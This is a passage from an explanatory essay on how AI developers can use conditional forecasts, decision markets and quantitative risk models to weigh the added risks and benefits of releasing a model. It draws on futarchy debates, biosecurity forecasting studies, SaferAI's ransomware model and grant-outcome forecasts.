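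Dynomight had already described a version in which they wouldn't be. Each day, a random draw ends trading, reveals the nature of coin B or does nothing, with the first two equally likely. Trading then has an even chance of ending before the news. A bet on coin B stands in all of those cases, and in 59% of the cases in which the news comes first. A contract is worth

0.59 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 74 cents,

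which beats the 60 cents for coin A. Here the wrong choice costs only one percentage point. But by the same calculation, coin B would be worth 62 cents, and would still win, if its chance of heads were only 45%.

Hanson's solution is to hold a separate market just before each possible decision time, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the options, so that no news can arrive between the price and the choice. A lab can do the same by asking for forecasts immediately before the vote and including delay as an option. But this doesn't help if the board already has test results that the forecasters haven't seen.

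For that case, Hanson suggests that decision makers reveal their information or that people with access to it trade. In the release example, publishing the test results removes the distortion. Forecasters would then give 11% with release and 3% without it after bad results, or 1% and 0.5% after good ones. These forecasts are more useful to the board than the causal forecasts of 3.0% and 1.0%, which average over both results. A board that has seen good results needs to know that release adds half a percentage point in its case, rather than the average of two points.

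Publication works when the choice depends on facts that people can write down, but less well when it depends on how worried individual directors are. Some results, such as a working method of attack, are too dangerous to publish, but the lab could show them to a small panel in confidence.

Insider trading is a weaker substitute. An employee who knows that the tests went badly could profit by buying "harm given release" at 1.1 cents, since it would be worth 11 cents. But the lab has only a 5% chance of releasing after bad results, so the employee will usually get a refund. A lab may also not want its staff to profit from a disaster.

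### Letting the prices decide

A more ambitious reply is to have the board commit to choosing whichever option has the better market price. Private information could then influence the choice only through the price. Anders_H accepts that this works in theory, provided the commitment is absolute and the exchange reverses all trades on the rejected option. It is difficult in practice because a board that cares about cyberattacks, medical research and revenue would have to combine them into one measure beforehand and then follow the result even if it disagreed.

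*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026) argues that markets can create confounding even under such a commitment. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would make the country slightly worse off. If traders believed that a market approves such a proposal only when the economy is strong, they would pay more for contracts on national welfare given approval than given rejection, and the market would therefore approve the bull.

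The essay's model makes the size of the bias clear. Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely, and that the market approves the bull in 70% of good times and 30% of bad ones. The price gap between approval and rejection is

effect of the bull + (0.7 − 0.3) × (welfare in good times − welfare in bad times).

In the essay's example, good times are worth half a unit of welfare more than bad ones, so the second term is 0.2. The bull could reduce welfare by almost that much and still be chosen. The bias can also work against a useful policy. Traders might predict lower welfare if a bailout is approved, because approval suggests that a crisis is coming.

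The 70% is an assumption. If traders thought that approval told them nothing about the economy, approval would be equally common in good and bad times, and the prices would be right. The essay therefore shows only that a harmful belief could sustain itself, although it claims that this would be the usual result. A trader with a lot of money could also break the pattern by selling approval contracts and buying rejection ones until rejection had the higher price, but would have to be confident that nobody else knew something important.

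A second post from 2026, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, gives an example that doesn't need a self-fulfilling belief. An online organisation with its own tradable token approves a proposal if traders value the token at least 2% more with the proposal than without it. Someone asks for $600,000 for an advertising campaign. There is a 20% chance that a large exchange will join the campaign, making it worth $1.2 million to token holders, and otherwise it is worth $100,000. The expected value is

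0.20 × $1.2 million + 0.80 × $0.1 million − $0.6 million = −$280,000.

But if the news about the exchange arrives during trading, the campaign is more likely to pass when the news is good, in which case it is worth a net $600,000. Traders who price the token assuming the campaign passes may therefore value the token highly enough for the campaign to be approved. The post acknowledges that this simple version overstates the bias, because the campaign would sometimes pass after bad news too. Knowledgeable traders may not correct the price, since they can buy early and sell as the price approaches the threshold.

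This is a realistic danger for an AI release, because whoever proposes the release can also choose when to ask for approval. A lab could ask while an important test is still running, so that forecasters predicting what would happen if the release were approved assume the test will go well. Letting market prices decide works best when there is a single measure of success, all the news is out before trading ends, and the proposer can't control the timing.

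There is little evidence from real organisations. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* cites Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study of prediction markets inside Ford, where employees bet on whether customers would like a car feature if the company tested it. Features that traded at low and middling prices did much worse than those prices implied. The essay suggests that traders may have assumed any feature worth testing had hidden merit. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz learned that Ford hadn't shown some of these features to customers and may have cancelled the bets on them. That alone could explain the pattern, and the essay calls the Ford evidence circumstantial.

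### Choosing at random

Choosing at random solves the problem because traders can't learn anything about the tests from a coin toss. Dynomight suggests rolling a twenty-sided die. If it lands on any number from 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision maker chooses freely, using the prices if they help. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and the decision maker chooses by coin toss.

The bets must be conditional on the coin toss having decided the choice, as well as on the option chosen. In the release example, suppose the lab lets a coin toss decide 5% of cases, but forecasters still answer for "release" whether or not the coin decided it. Their forecasts would move only from 1.1% and 2.6% to about 1.2% and 2.4%. The lab would need to toss the coin in 38% of cases just to make the two forecasts equal. If the question covers only the cases decided by a coin toss, the forecasts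 are 3.0% and 1.0%, however rare those cases are.

Hanson would randomly reject 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise adopt, because abandoning a planned change usually does less harm than making an unwanted one. A lab using this method would withhold one in twenty of the models it was about to release. Hanson expects this to give good estimates for not adopting a change, but a reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejection. In the release example they would, because the forecast for withholding would still be 2.3% without that condition but 0.5% with it, compared with 1.1% for release. This comparison is fair for the models the lab wants to release, nearly all of which have good tests, but it doesn't show what releasing the others would do.

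Few boards would risk releasing a model with bad test results on a coin toss. Even Dynomight hoped that NATO would not randomise its decision about a no-fly zone. One way to reduce the risk is to make random decisions very rare and raise the stakes of the bets to match. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* defends this approach. "EDT" is evidential decision theory, which ranks options by what choosing them would indicate. One suggestion in the post's discussion is to run a thousand markets on different questions and let only one, drawn at random, count.

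The parasitic-futarchy essay objects that manipulation is cheap when bets rarely settle. Suppose bets count 1% of the time and, in the remaining cases, officials award a contract to the company with the higher price 80% of the time. A company that props up its own price loses its stake in only 0.5% of cases, so it could afford to stake almost 160 times the contract's value. The essay also objects that traders would start pricing in the officials' use of the market. This objection is weaker because the bets pay out only after a coin toss, when the officials have no say. Manipulation remains a danger, and it would be a serious one if a lab had billions of dollars of revenue depending on a release.

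A lab can more easily randomise smaller choices, such as which vetted organisations get access first. Doing so would show how access affects those organisations, but it would reveal little about a worldwide attack.

Another approach is to use accidental randomness. Hanson has proposed election markets whose bets count only if the vote is nearly tied, so that chance decides the winner. Dynomight points out that a close result can itself have consequences, such as riots. The method also works poorly for a board of seven, because a 4–3 vote isn't close to random when all seven directors have read the same test results.

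### Separate forecasts for what the board might know

If the lab can't publish its results, it can ask for forecasts under each possible result. In the release example, that means four forecasts: harm with and without release after bad test results, and harm with and without release after good ones. Weighting the bad and good cases by 20% and 80% gives the causal forecasts of 3.0% and 1.0%. This works if the test results are the only thing that influences both the decision and the harm.

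Each yes-or-no fact that might affect the board doubles the number of forecasts needed. With four options and five such facts, each outcome needs 4 × 2⁵ = 128 forecasts. Anders_H considers the method impractical for markets because it needs so many forecasts and because people may disagree about which facts matter. A panel can keep the number manageable by using only the one or two facts most likely to change the vote.

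Those facts must also come before the choice. Suppose a lab wants separate forecasts according to whether a rival releases a similar model in the spring. If the lab's own release could prompt the rival to release, holding the rival's behaviour fixed would remove part of the effect the board wants to measure.

When the best available estimate rests on an assumption that nobody can check, the forecaster should state the assumption so that readers can question it. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) estimates how much a candidate named Platner was hurting the Democrats' chances in an election by comparing movements in the price of a Democratic win with movements in the price of his dropping out. If news raises the chance that he drops out by 20 points and the chance of a win by 2 points, his dropping out would seem to raise the chance of a win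 by 2 ÷ 20, or 10 points. Marginal Revolution's own estimate was similar, at about 10 points. It says that this assumes the news mainly changed his chance of leaving, without separately changing the party's prospects.

### FutureSearch's four conditions

FutureSearch tries to get causal forecasts by changing the instructions it gives a language model. Its standard text asks the model to imagine being in the room with the decision maker, who will decide soon and listen to the model's advice. The model must forecast each alternative "as a separate hypothetical, all things considered" and account for all the consequences of the decision, including how other people react.

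A choice can have effects through what other people infer from it. If a lab publicly refuses to release a model, rivals may become nervous and test their own models more carefully. The forecast should include that extra testing because it is an effect of the refusal. The forecaster may also infer from the refusal that the lab's tests went badly, but the refusal didn't cause those results, because the tests were over before the vote. FutureSearch adds that one decision can have several legitimate causal forecasts. For example, an anonymous grant won't attract other donors in the way a public one might. A lab should likewise say whether it would announce a decision to withhold a model.

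The method depends on FutureSearch's four conditions, each of which removes a reason for the forecaster to consider what led to the choice. A staged release is a useful test of these conditions. Suppose a lab plans to give access to 200 vetted organisations on 1 February, paying customers on 1 May and everyone on 1 August, and its board can stop the release at either of the later dates.

The first condition is that one specific person decides. If a committee decides, forecasters start guessing what persuaded the majority, and a regulator with a veto gives them more to guess about. The lab can reduce this problem by treating the board's vote as a single choice and giving forecasters the same papers as the directors. It can't eliminate the problem, because directors may also act on conversations that aren't in the papers.

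The second condition, supplying the context, is easiest to meet for the February step. The lab can share its tests, monitoring plans and reasons for considering a release. By May it will also know how the first 200 organisations used the model, which forecasters in January can't take into account.

That gap is also why the release only partly meets the third condition, that the decision is soon. If forecasters in January suppose that the board will give everyone access on 1 August, that implies nothing went badly wrong in the first two stages, so their forecast would be too low for the same reason as the 1.1% in the release example. The lab should instead ask in January for a forecast conditional on starting the staged plan, with the board free to stop it, and ask again just before each later step.

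The fourth condition, that the decision is hard to undo, causes the most trouble. A lab that can withdraw access would probably do so after bad news, so forecasters asked to assume that the model stays available for a year will also assume that the year went well. Making the forecast conditional only on the outcome of the 1 February vote avoids this. Publishing the weights would satisfy the condition much better, because they can't be recalled, but that would be a very bad reason to publish them.

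Evidence that the instructions work is limited. FutureSearch, which sells the tool, says the model's reasoning seems as good as a great human adviser's, but it offers no test against independently measured effects. The company also cites its forecaster's track record, though accurate forecasts of what happened don't establish that the predicted differences between options were right.

A lab can still use the wording with a human panel with little effort. It could ask each forecaster, "You have read the same test results as the board. Suppose the board now approves the staged plan, and you learn nothing more about this model or its rivals from the vote. What is the probability of the attack?" The panel should answer the same question for every other option and give written reasons. If a forecaster's reasons include a guess about why the board voted as it did, the lab should ask for a new forecast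 without that guess.

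## Estimating the added risk of each option

Once the questions are ready, the panel has to estimate the risk of each option as a number. The organisers can ask directly for the total risk, or they can break the harm into parts, ask about each part and combine the answers in a simulation.

### Asking for the total risk

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that asked participants to estimate total risk. The 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do, and under assumptions about safeguards.

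| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but companies protect their models and the law requires screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers about AI's abilities were similar. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025.

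The experts gave the 1.5% figure when asked to suppose that AI passed the test in early 2026, so it can't be taken as their estimate of the risk once a model has really passed. For someone who expected a pass after 2030, one that early would mean AI was advancing much faster than they had thought, probably in other dangerous skills too. The 1.5% therefore mixes the effect of one ability with what an early pass would signal about others. But an expert who learns that a model really has passed may decide that the test was easier than it looked, so the experts would need to forecast again knowing the result.

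The 0.3% forecast is unconditional, so it already includes some chance that AI will have the ability. The risk without the ability would be lower. If an expert thought there was a 10% chance that AI would have it, their forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% would imply a risk of about 0.17% without it, because 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%. A developer can avoid this problem by explicitly asking experts for a forecast under "no release".

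The institute's charts give a 95% confidence interval for each median. This shows how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, not how much the experts disagreed. With enough participants, the interval would be narrow even if half of them thought the risk was negligible. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, in a later survey, forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after participants saw each other's answers and the results of a laboratory trial of AI help for novices. Most participants also slightly lowered their forecasts for 2028. Some of the convergence may have come from the evidence and some from a wish to agree.

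A developer should collect each person's forecasts for every option and calculate the difference between options separately for each person, because the difference between two medians can be misleading. Suppose three experts put the risk without release at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2.0%, and the risk with release at 1.5%, 0.4% and 2.1%, respectively. The medians are 0.3% and 1.5%, so their difference is 1.2 percentage points. But the added risks calculated for each expert are 1.4, 0.1 and 0.1 points, with a median of 0.1.

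### Separating a developer's safeguards from everyone else's

The 0.4% figure applies only if companies both keep their models' weights private and guard against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and major economies require makers of DNA and other genetic material to check their customers and orders. No single developer can impose that requirement or protect its rivals' models, so the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% doesn't show how much one company's safeguards would reduce the risk.

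To find out, the organisers can ask for a forecast under each combination of measures. In the table below, only the 1.25% and the 0.4% come from the study, and the other figures are invented. The table uses the 1.25% as the forecast for a world with none of the measures.

| Who adopts the model safeguards | No screening law | Screening law |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.25% | 0.70% |
| This developer only | 1.10% | 0.63% |
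| All developers | 0.75% | 0.40% |

Here, the developer's own safeguards reduce the risk by 0.15 points without the law and by 0.07 points with it. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, whatever the developer does, the expected reduction is

0.70 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.07 ≈ 0.13 points.

That is about a seventh of the 0.85 points that the whole package removes. A suitable question would be: "Suppose this developer adopts the attached safeguards, other developers keep their current safeguards and no screening law takes effect before 2029. What is the probability of such an epidemic in 2028?"

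The study also asks what would happen if AI had certain abilities, but a developer can't choose whether AI has them. Each question therefore has to name an option and its safeguards.

### Building a model of the harm

The alternative is to work out how the harm would happen and estimate each part. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Its two lead authors work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk. The team chose the nine by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropping combinations that were unrealistic, rare or unlikely to benefit from AI.

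Their most detailed example is ransomware. A gang of about ten professionals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands money. The model estimates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of gangs, the number of attempts each gang makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

The researchers first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. The columns below give the 5th percentile, the most likely value and the 95th percentile.

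| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting in through a flaw in a public-facing system | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding the important systems and data | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
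| Gathering the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Controlling the malware from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copying the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. Each probability is conditional on the previous step working. Multiplying the most likely values gives about an 8% chance of getting the data out, before the gang has encrypted anything.

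The number of gangs itself comes from a chain of estimates. Murray and colleagues started with 700 groups that rent ransomware from its makers and assumed that about 200 were professional gangs. They assumed that 40% of those attack companies of the right size, which leaves 80, and that 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a software flaw, so they applied that share to the 32 and got roughly ten gangs.

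They estimated the number of attempts in three ways. A gang has enough working time for about 150 a year, past successes suggest 350, and a gang that wants one ransom a month to stay motivated would need 400. They chose 200, giving most weight to the estimate from working time.

Ten gangs making 200 attempts each per year make 2,000 attempts in total. Murray and colleagues use a round 10% for the chance that an attack works technically, which gives 200 successful break-ins. They assume that about 30% of those lead to a ransom payment, which gives 60 payments a year. If each break-in did $500,000 of damage (an invented figure), the annual total would be $100 million.

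### Adding AI to the model

The researchers estimated AI's effect using two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers might tell an expert that an AI can solve every puzzle up to a certain difficulty, then ask how likely the gang would be to gain administrator rights with its help.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, although the researchers left out factors already at 85% or more. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that this format is meant to reduce overconfidence. The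 experts then discussed their answers in a session run by superforecasters and gave a second set of estimates. SaferAI estimates that this one scenario required about $10,000 and eight weeks.

A simulation combines the experts' answers by picking an expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. After many repetitions, the results show how likely different levels of damage are.

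The simulation is necessary because multiplying most likely values gives too low a total when the ranges are lopsided. For quantities such as the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

If the low and high figures in the table were the absolute limits, the mean number of gangs would be (1 + 40 + 40) ÷ 6 = 13.5, and the mean number of attempts would be 229. Multiplying them gives about 3,100 attempts a year instead of 2,000.

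The width of a range can therefore change the estimated risk even when the best guess stays the same. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different specialists. In two scenarios, the results implied that the AI of late 2025 made attacks less damaging. This was partly because the model expected clumsy AI tools to hinder expert attackers, and partly because it often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. If an estimator replaced 1, 10 and 40 gangs with 8, 10 and 12, the mean would fall from 13.5 to 10, and AI would seem to have cut the risk by a quarter.

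Claude and human experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the two sets of estimates of how much AI multiplies the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

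A developer would also need to replace this pre-AI baseline with one that includes the AI attackers could already get. To find the added risk of a release, the developer should run the risk model once with that baseline and once with the new AI model available too.

### Are detailed questions better than direct ones?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the detailed risk model gives better estimates. In an online discussion of SaferAI's work, he suggested showing cybersecurity experts the new AI model, describing what it can do and asking them directly for the expected damage, so that they could use everything they know about it. He didn't think people could learn much from test scores about the likely impact of a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) accepts part of this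 point, since it treats capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate and not as the estimate itself.

Roger's main concern is that the multiplication leaves things out. If AI makes an attack very profitable, the number of attackers may rise sharply. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. AI could also make new kinds of attack possible, or help defenders find flaws first. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for all of this, while a fixed set of factors may miss something that would change the answer severalfold.

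Jakub Kryś, who co-wrote the cyber report, replied that experts at SaferAI's workshops found narrow questions easier to think about and agree on. He referred to a standard textbook on expert judgement that cites studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates. He also worried that experts asked for a total would each imagine a different scenario. But he conceded that combining the parts might lose any accuracy gained from the narrow questions.

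Roger answered that easier agreement is a poor reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the steps, and the organisers hide that disagreement when they choose the structure themselves.

This is the stronger argument about the total. Nobody in the exchange had compared the two methods on AI-assisted cyberattacks, and SaferAI had not yet checked its models against real incidents. The older studies are some evidence in favor of asking detailed questions, but Kryś himself wasn't sure they applied to this kind of model. The detailed model has a clearer advantage in showing where the risk comes from, which a developer needs to know to design safeguards. Roger also wants experts to explain their forecasts, with explicit models if they like, so that others can check them.

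A developer can combine direct estimates with the detailed model. Each expert first gives a total for every option, then works through the model and finally gives a new total. If an expert's direct estimate of added risk is two points and the model's is half a point, the organisers should ask whether the model leaves out something important or the expert has counted the same danger twice.

### Which factors each option changes

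A model used for a release decision has to show how the options differ. The developer in the running example worries about a $1 billion attack, so its model needs the number of serious attempts in a year and the chance that each one succeeds. If *n* attempts each succeed independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The invented figures below reproduce the probabilities in the developer's original table.

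| Option | Serious attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Probability of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 57 | 0.090% | 5.0% |
| Three-month delay | 52 | 0.083% | 4.2% |
| Restricted access | 42 | 0.085% | 3.5% |
| No release | 38 | 0.080% | 3.0% |

Full release adds 19 attempts because more people can get help from the model. Delayed release adds about 14 because they have it for only nine months. Restricted access adds four, from dishonest customers and stolen accounts.

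If full release only increased the number of attempts, the risk would rise from 3.0% to 4.5%. If it only raised the success rate, the risk would rise to 3.4%. This developer should therefore put more effort into stopping misuse than into making each attack less likely to work, which two direct forecasts of 5.0% and 3.0% would not have shown.

Safeguards affect how many attackers can use the model's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues left this out because they assumed that determined attackers could get full access to any model, but they suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets it. Forecasters need to account for repeated tries in that probability. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, ten independent tries give an attacker a 65% chance of getting through. Monitoring that closes the account after the third try would cut this to 27%, if the attacker can't open another.

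Delaying release or restricting access can lower the chance that each attempted attack succeeds, because companies can find and repair flaws before most attackers have the model. Murray and colleagues assume that defences stay fixed because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. A developer that made the same assumption would undervalue delay and restricted access, since giving defenders time is much of the reason for choosing them.

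The size of the harm also needs separate treatment. The cyber model produces an expected loss in dollars, which makes it easy to compare risks with benefits. But an expected loss of $100 million could mean a hundred attacks costing $1 million each, or a 10% chance of one costing $1 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find extreme losses hard to estimate, and that a decision maker may prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed a stated amount. Their nine scenarios also cover only part of cybercrime, so adding them up wouldn't give the total risk.

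### When the factors move together

Multiplying average values works only if the factors vary independently, and with AI they probably don't. If a model is more useful to criminals than expected, there may be more gangs, more attempts, more successes and more damage per success, all at once.

Suppose each of those four factors could turn out to be either half or one and a half times its expected value, with equal chances. If they vary independently, the average total is the same as the product of the expected values. If they all go up or down together, the average is

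(0.5⁴ + 1.5⁴) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.6

times as large. SaferAI's simulation captures some of this, because it takes all the factors from one expert at a time, and an expert who is pessimistic about one may be pessimistic about the others. But it draws each expert's factors independently. Kryś said that statistical tools called copulas could link them, though experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link as well.

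The steps of an attack also depend on each other. For example, half of all companies might be badly defended, so that attackers pass each of three steps 90% of the time, and the other half well defended, so that attackers pass each step 10% of the time. Averaged over all companies, each step has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The true chance of passing all three is (0.9³ + 0.1³) ÷ 2 = 36.5%. Attackers who pass the first step are usually inside a badly defended company, so their chance of passing the second is 82%, and those who pass the second have an 89% chance of passing the third.

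Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed, given that the previous step succeeded. This is the right question, but experts may forget the condition and give an average for all companies. The organisers can remind them by asking what sort of company the attacker has probably broken into by that point.

An estimate can also use the same assumption twice. The figure of 350 attempts a year came from dividing known successes by a 10% success rate. If the true rate is 5%, the same calculation gives 700 attempts, and the number of successful attacks doesn't change. Someone who corrected the success rate but kept the figure of 350 attempts would mistakenly halve the estimated risk.

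Each run of the simulation should use the same rivals, attackers and defences for every option, change only what the option changes, and then subtract one risk from the other. Uncertainty about the shared conditions can then cancel out. Suppose an expert thinks the risk without release is either 1% or 5%, depending on how good rival models are, and that release adds one point in either case. The added risk is then one point, however good the rivals are. But if the simulation draws the quality of rival models separately for each option, it will sometimes subtract 5% from 2% and sometimes 1% from 6%, so the added risk will seem to range from minus three to plus five points.

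### Forecasting rare failures from tests

One factor a developer can measure before release is how often its model misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests a new model on a random sample of real user traffic and uses the failure rate to predict the rate after release. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour tracked, the method was right 84% of the time about whether the rate would rise or fall. For six of nine categories of forbidden content, it estimated the rate more accurately than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did.

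The researchers compared predicted and actual rates in 60 cases from three OpenAI models. For GPT-5.4, they made the forecast without seeing the outcome. The correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale is encouraging, but it mainly shows that the method can distinguish common failures from rare ones. The correlation would be the same even if every prediction were three times too low, but a risk model that used those predictions would be badly wrong.

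Some failures are so rare that a test of reasonable size will probably miss them. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has only a 1% chance of including even one case. After release, 100 million requests would produce about a hundred cases.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict such failures from a much smaller test. The method scores each test request by how close the model came to failing, for example by the probability that it would produce a forbidden answer, even if it didn't. It then uses how the highest score rises with the number of requests to forecast the highest score among many more. Suppose the highest score is one in a million among 100 requests, one in 100,000 among 1,000 and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, the highest score among a million requests will be about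 one in 100.

The pattern doesn't always continue. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested. Such errors may occur when a rare kind of request appears after release but not in the test. The paper proposes training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast.

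The developer in the example would need a different test for each option. Ordinary traffic is a reasonable guide to the risk of full release, although it may contain few requests from skilled attackers. Under restricted access, 200 organisations would spend much of their time asking the model to break into their own software. They would send far fewer requests in total, but a much larger share would involve working attacks, so ordinary traffic is a poor guide to the risk of that option. The developer should test the model on requests from security professionals before estimating it.

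## Estimating benefits and weighing them against added risk

The benefit of an option, like its added risk, is a difference from the baseline. If chemists using a rival's model would make the same discovery a month later, releasing the developer's model only brings the discovery forward by a month.

### What counts as a benefit

The main benefit of the model that finds security holes is cyber defence, because repairs can reach users before attackers find the flaws. The model may also save programmers time and help scientists get results sooner. The developer's revenue overlaps with all of these benefits. If a company pays $1 million for access and saves $3 million worth of work, the total gain is $3 million minus the cost of running the model. The $1 million payment only determines how the customer and the developer share that gain.

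Revenue also leaves out most of what users gain. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults what payment they would accept to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying the 2026 average by 115 million adult users and twelve months gives their total of $172 billion a year. This total excludes what users pay for chatbots. People who give up a product also stop paying for it, so the payment they ask for reflects only its value above the price (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *What is generative AI worth?*).

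Slides by Collis compare a $97 billion gain to American consumers in 2024 with revenue of about $7 billion, which would mean that users received about 93% of the total. Innovators have usually kept even less than the remaining 7%. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that they captured about 2.2% of the gains from innovation in American business after the Second World War.

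These surveys compare having every chatbot with having none. A board needs to know the value of adding one more model when people can already use the others, and that value could be far smaller. The average also depends on a minority of users who value the tools highly. The median user in 2026 would have accepted $11.40 to give up the tools, and in Collis's figures 44% of users would do so for $1, while 12% would refuse $400.

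Revenue can overstate the public benefit too. If customers switch from a rival's model that works equally well, the developer might earn $1 billion while the public gains almost nothing.

### Benefits that arrive late and benefits that never arrive

Suppose full release would produce $10 billion of benefits over twelve months, spread evenly. A three-month delay leaves nine months of benefits, or $7.5 billion. Some of the missing $2.5 billion may be delayed rather than lost, since a scientific result that arrives in June instead of March is still useful from June onwards. But a security fix that arrives in June is too late to prevent attackers from shutting down a hospital in March, so that benefit is lost.

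How much benefit users lose from a three-month delay depends largely on when the developer's next model arrives. If it arrives on schedule and replaces the current one, users permanently lose three months of access to the current model. If every later model also slips by three months, users wait longer for each improvement, and the losses continue for years.

The length of the window can also change the estimated loss from a delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path with a smaller share of a growing supply. In one version of this policy, customers lose all the value of the developer's services when the loss is measured over two years, but only 13% when it is measured over five.

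Withholding a model doesn't always prevent its benefits either. The running example assumes a lag of six to seven months, so an open-weight equivalent would arrive around August 2027 and bring many of the same benefits. From then on, full release would have a much smaller advantage over no release. Forecasters should make the same assumption about rivals when estimating benefits as when estimating harms.

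### Forecasting what a grant would achieve

Grantmakers face a similar problem, since a project may succeed without their money. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* applied its decision forecasts to 18 AI safety proposals open at the end of July 2026, with requests from $50,000 to $2.9 million. For each one, the company's AI forecaster estimated a baseline chance of success if a donor gave nothing, then the chance if the donor gave part or all of the request.

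A project succeeded if, by the end of 2028, a named outsider had taken a costly, public action that relied on its work. FutureSearch wrote a specific test for each proposal. ControlAI, a campaign group, needed 250 parliamentarians backing its public statements. Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, needed two AI companies or government institutes to report using them in official tests. Full funding raised the forecast chance of success by 3 to 31 percentage points. Five of the results are below, and they also appear in FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision*.

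| Proposal | No grant | Partial grant | Full grant | Gain from full grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 39% | 54% ($250,000) | 70% ($1 million) | 31 points |
| GPAI Policy Lab | 11% | 16% ($250,000) | 27% ($2.47 million) | 16 points |
| Transluce | 21% | 25% ($500,000) | 31% ($1.96 million) | 10 points |
| PauseAI US | 7% | 10% ($100,000) | 15% ($450,000) | 8 points |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 78% | 79% ($50,000) | 81% ($171,000) | 3 points |

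With full funding, Tarbell is more likely to succeed than ControlAI, but the money raises Tarbell's chance of success by much less. ControlAI's first $250,000 raises its chance of success by 15 percentage points, and the next $750,000 adds only 16. Similarly, the first few hundred customers may account for a large share of a model's benefits.

The gains don't measure benefit in a common unit, because a signature from a parliamentarian and a citation in a government report may be worth very different amounts. FutureSearch warns against reading the table as a ranking of merit. It also left out proposals that didn't fit its definition of success, such as those meant mainly to raise awareness.

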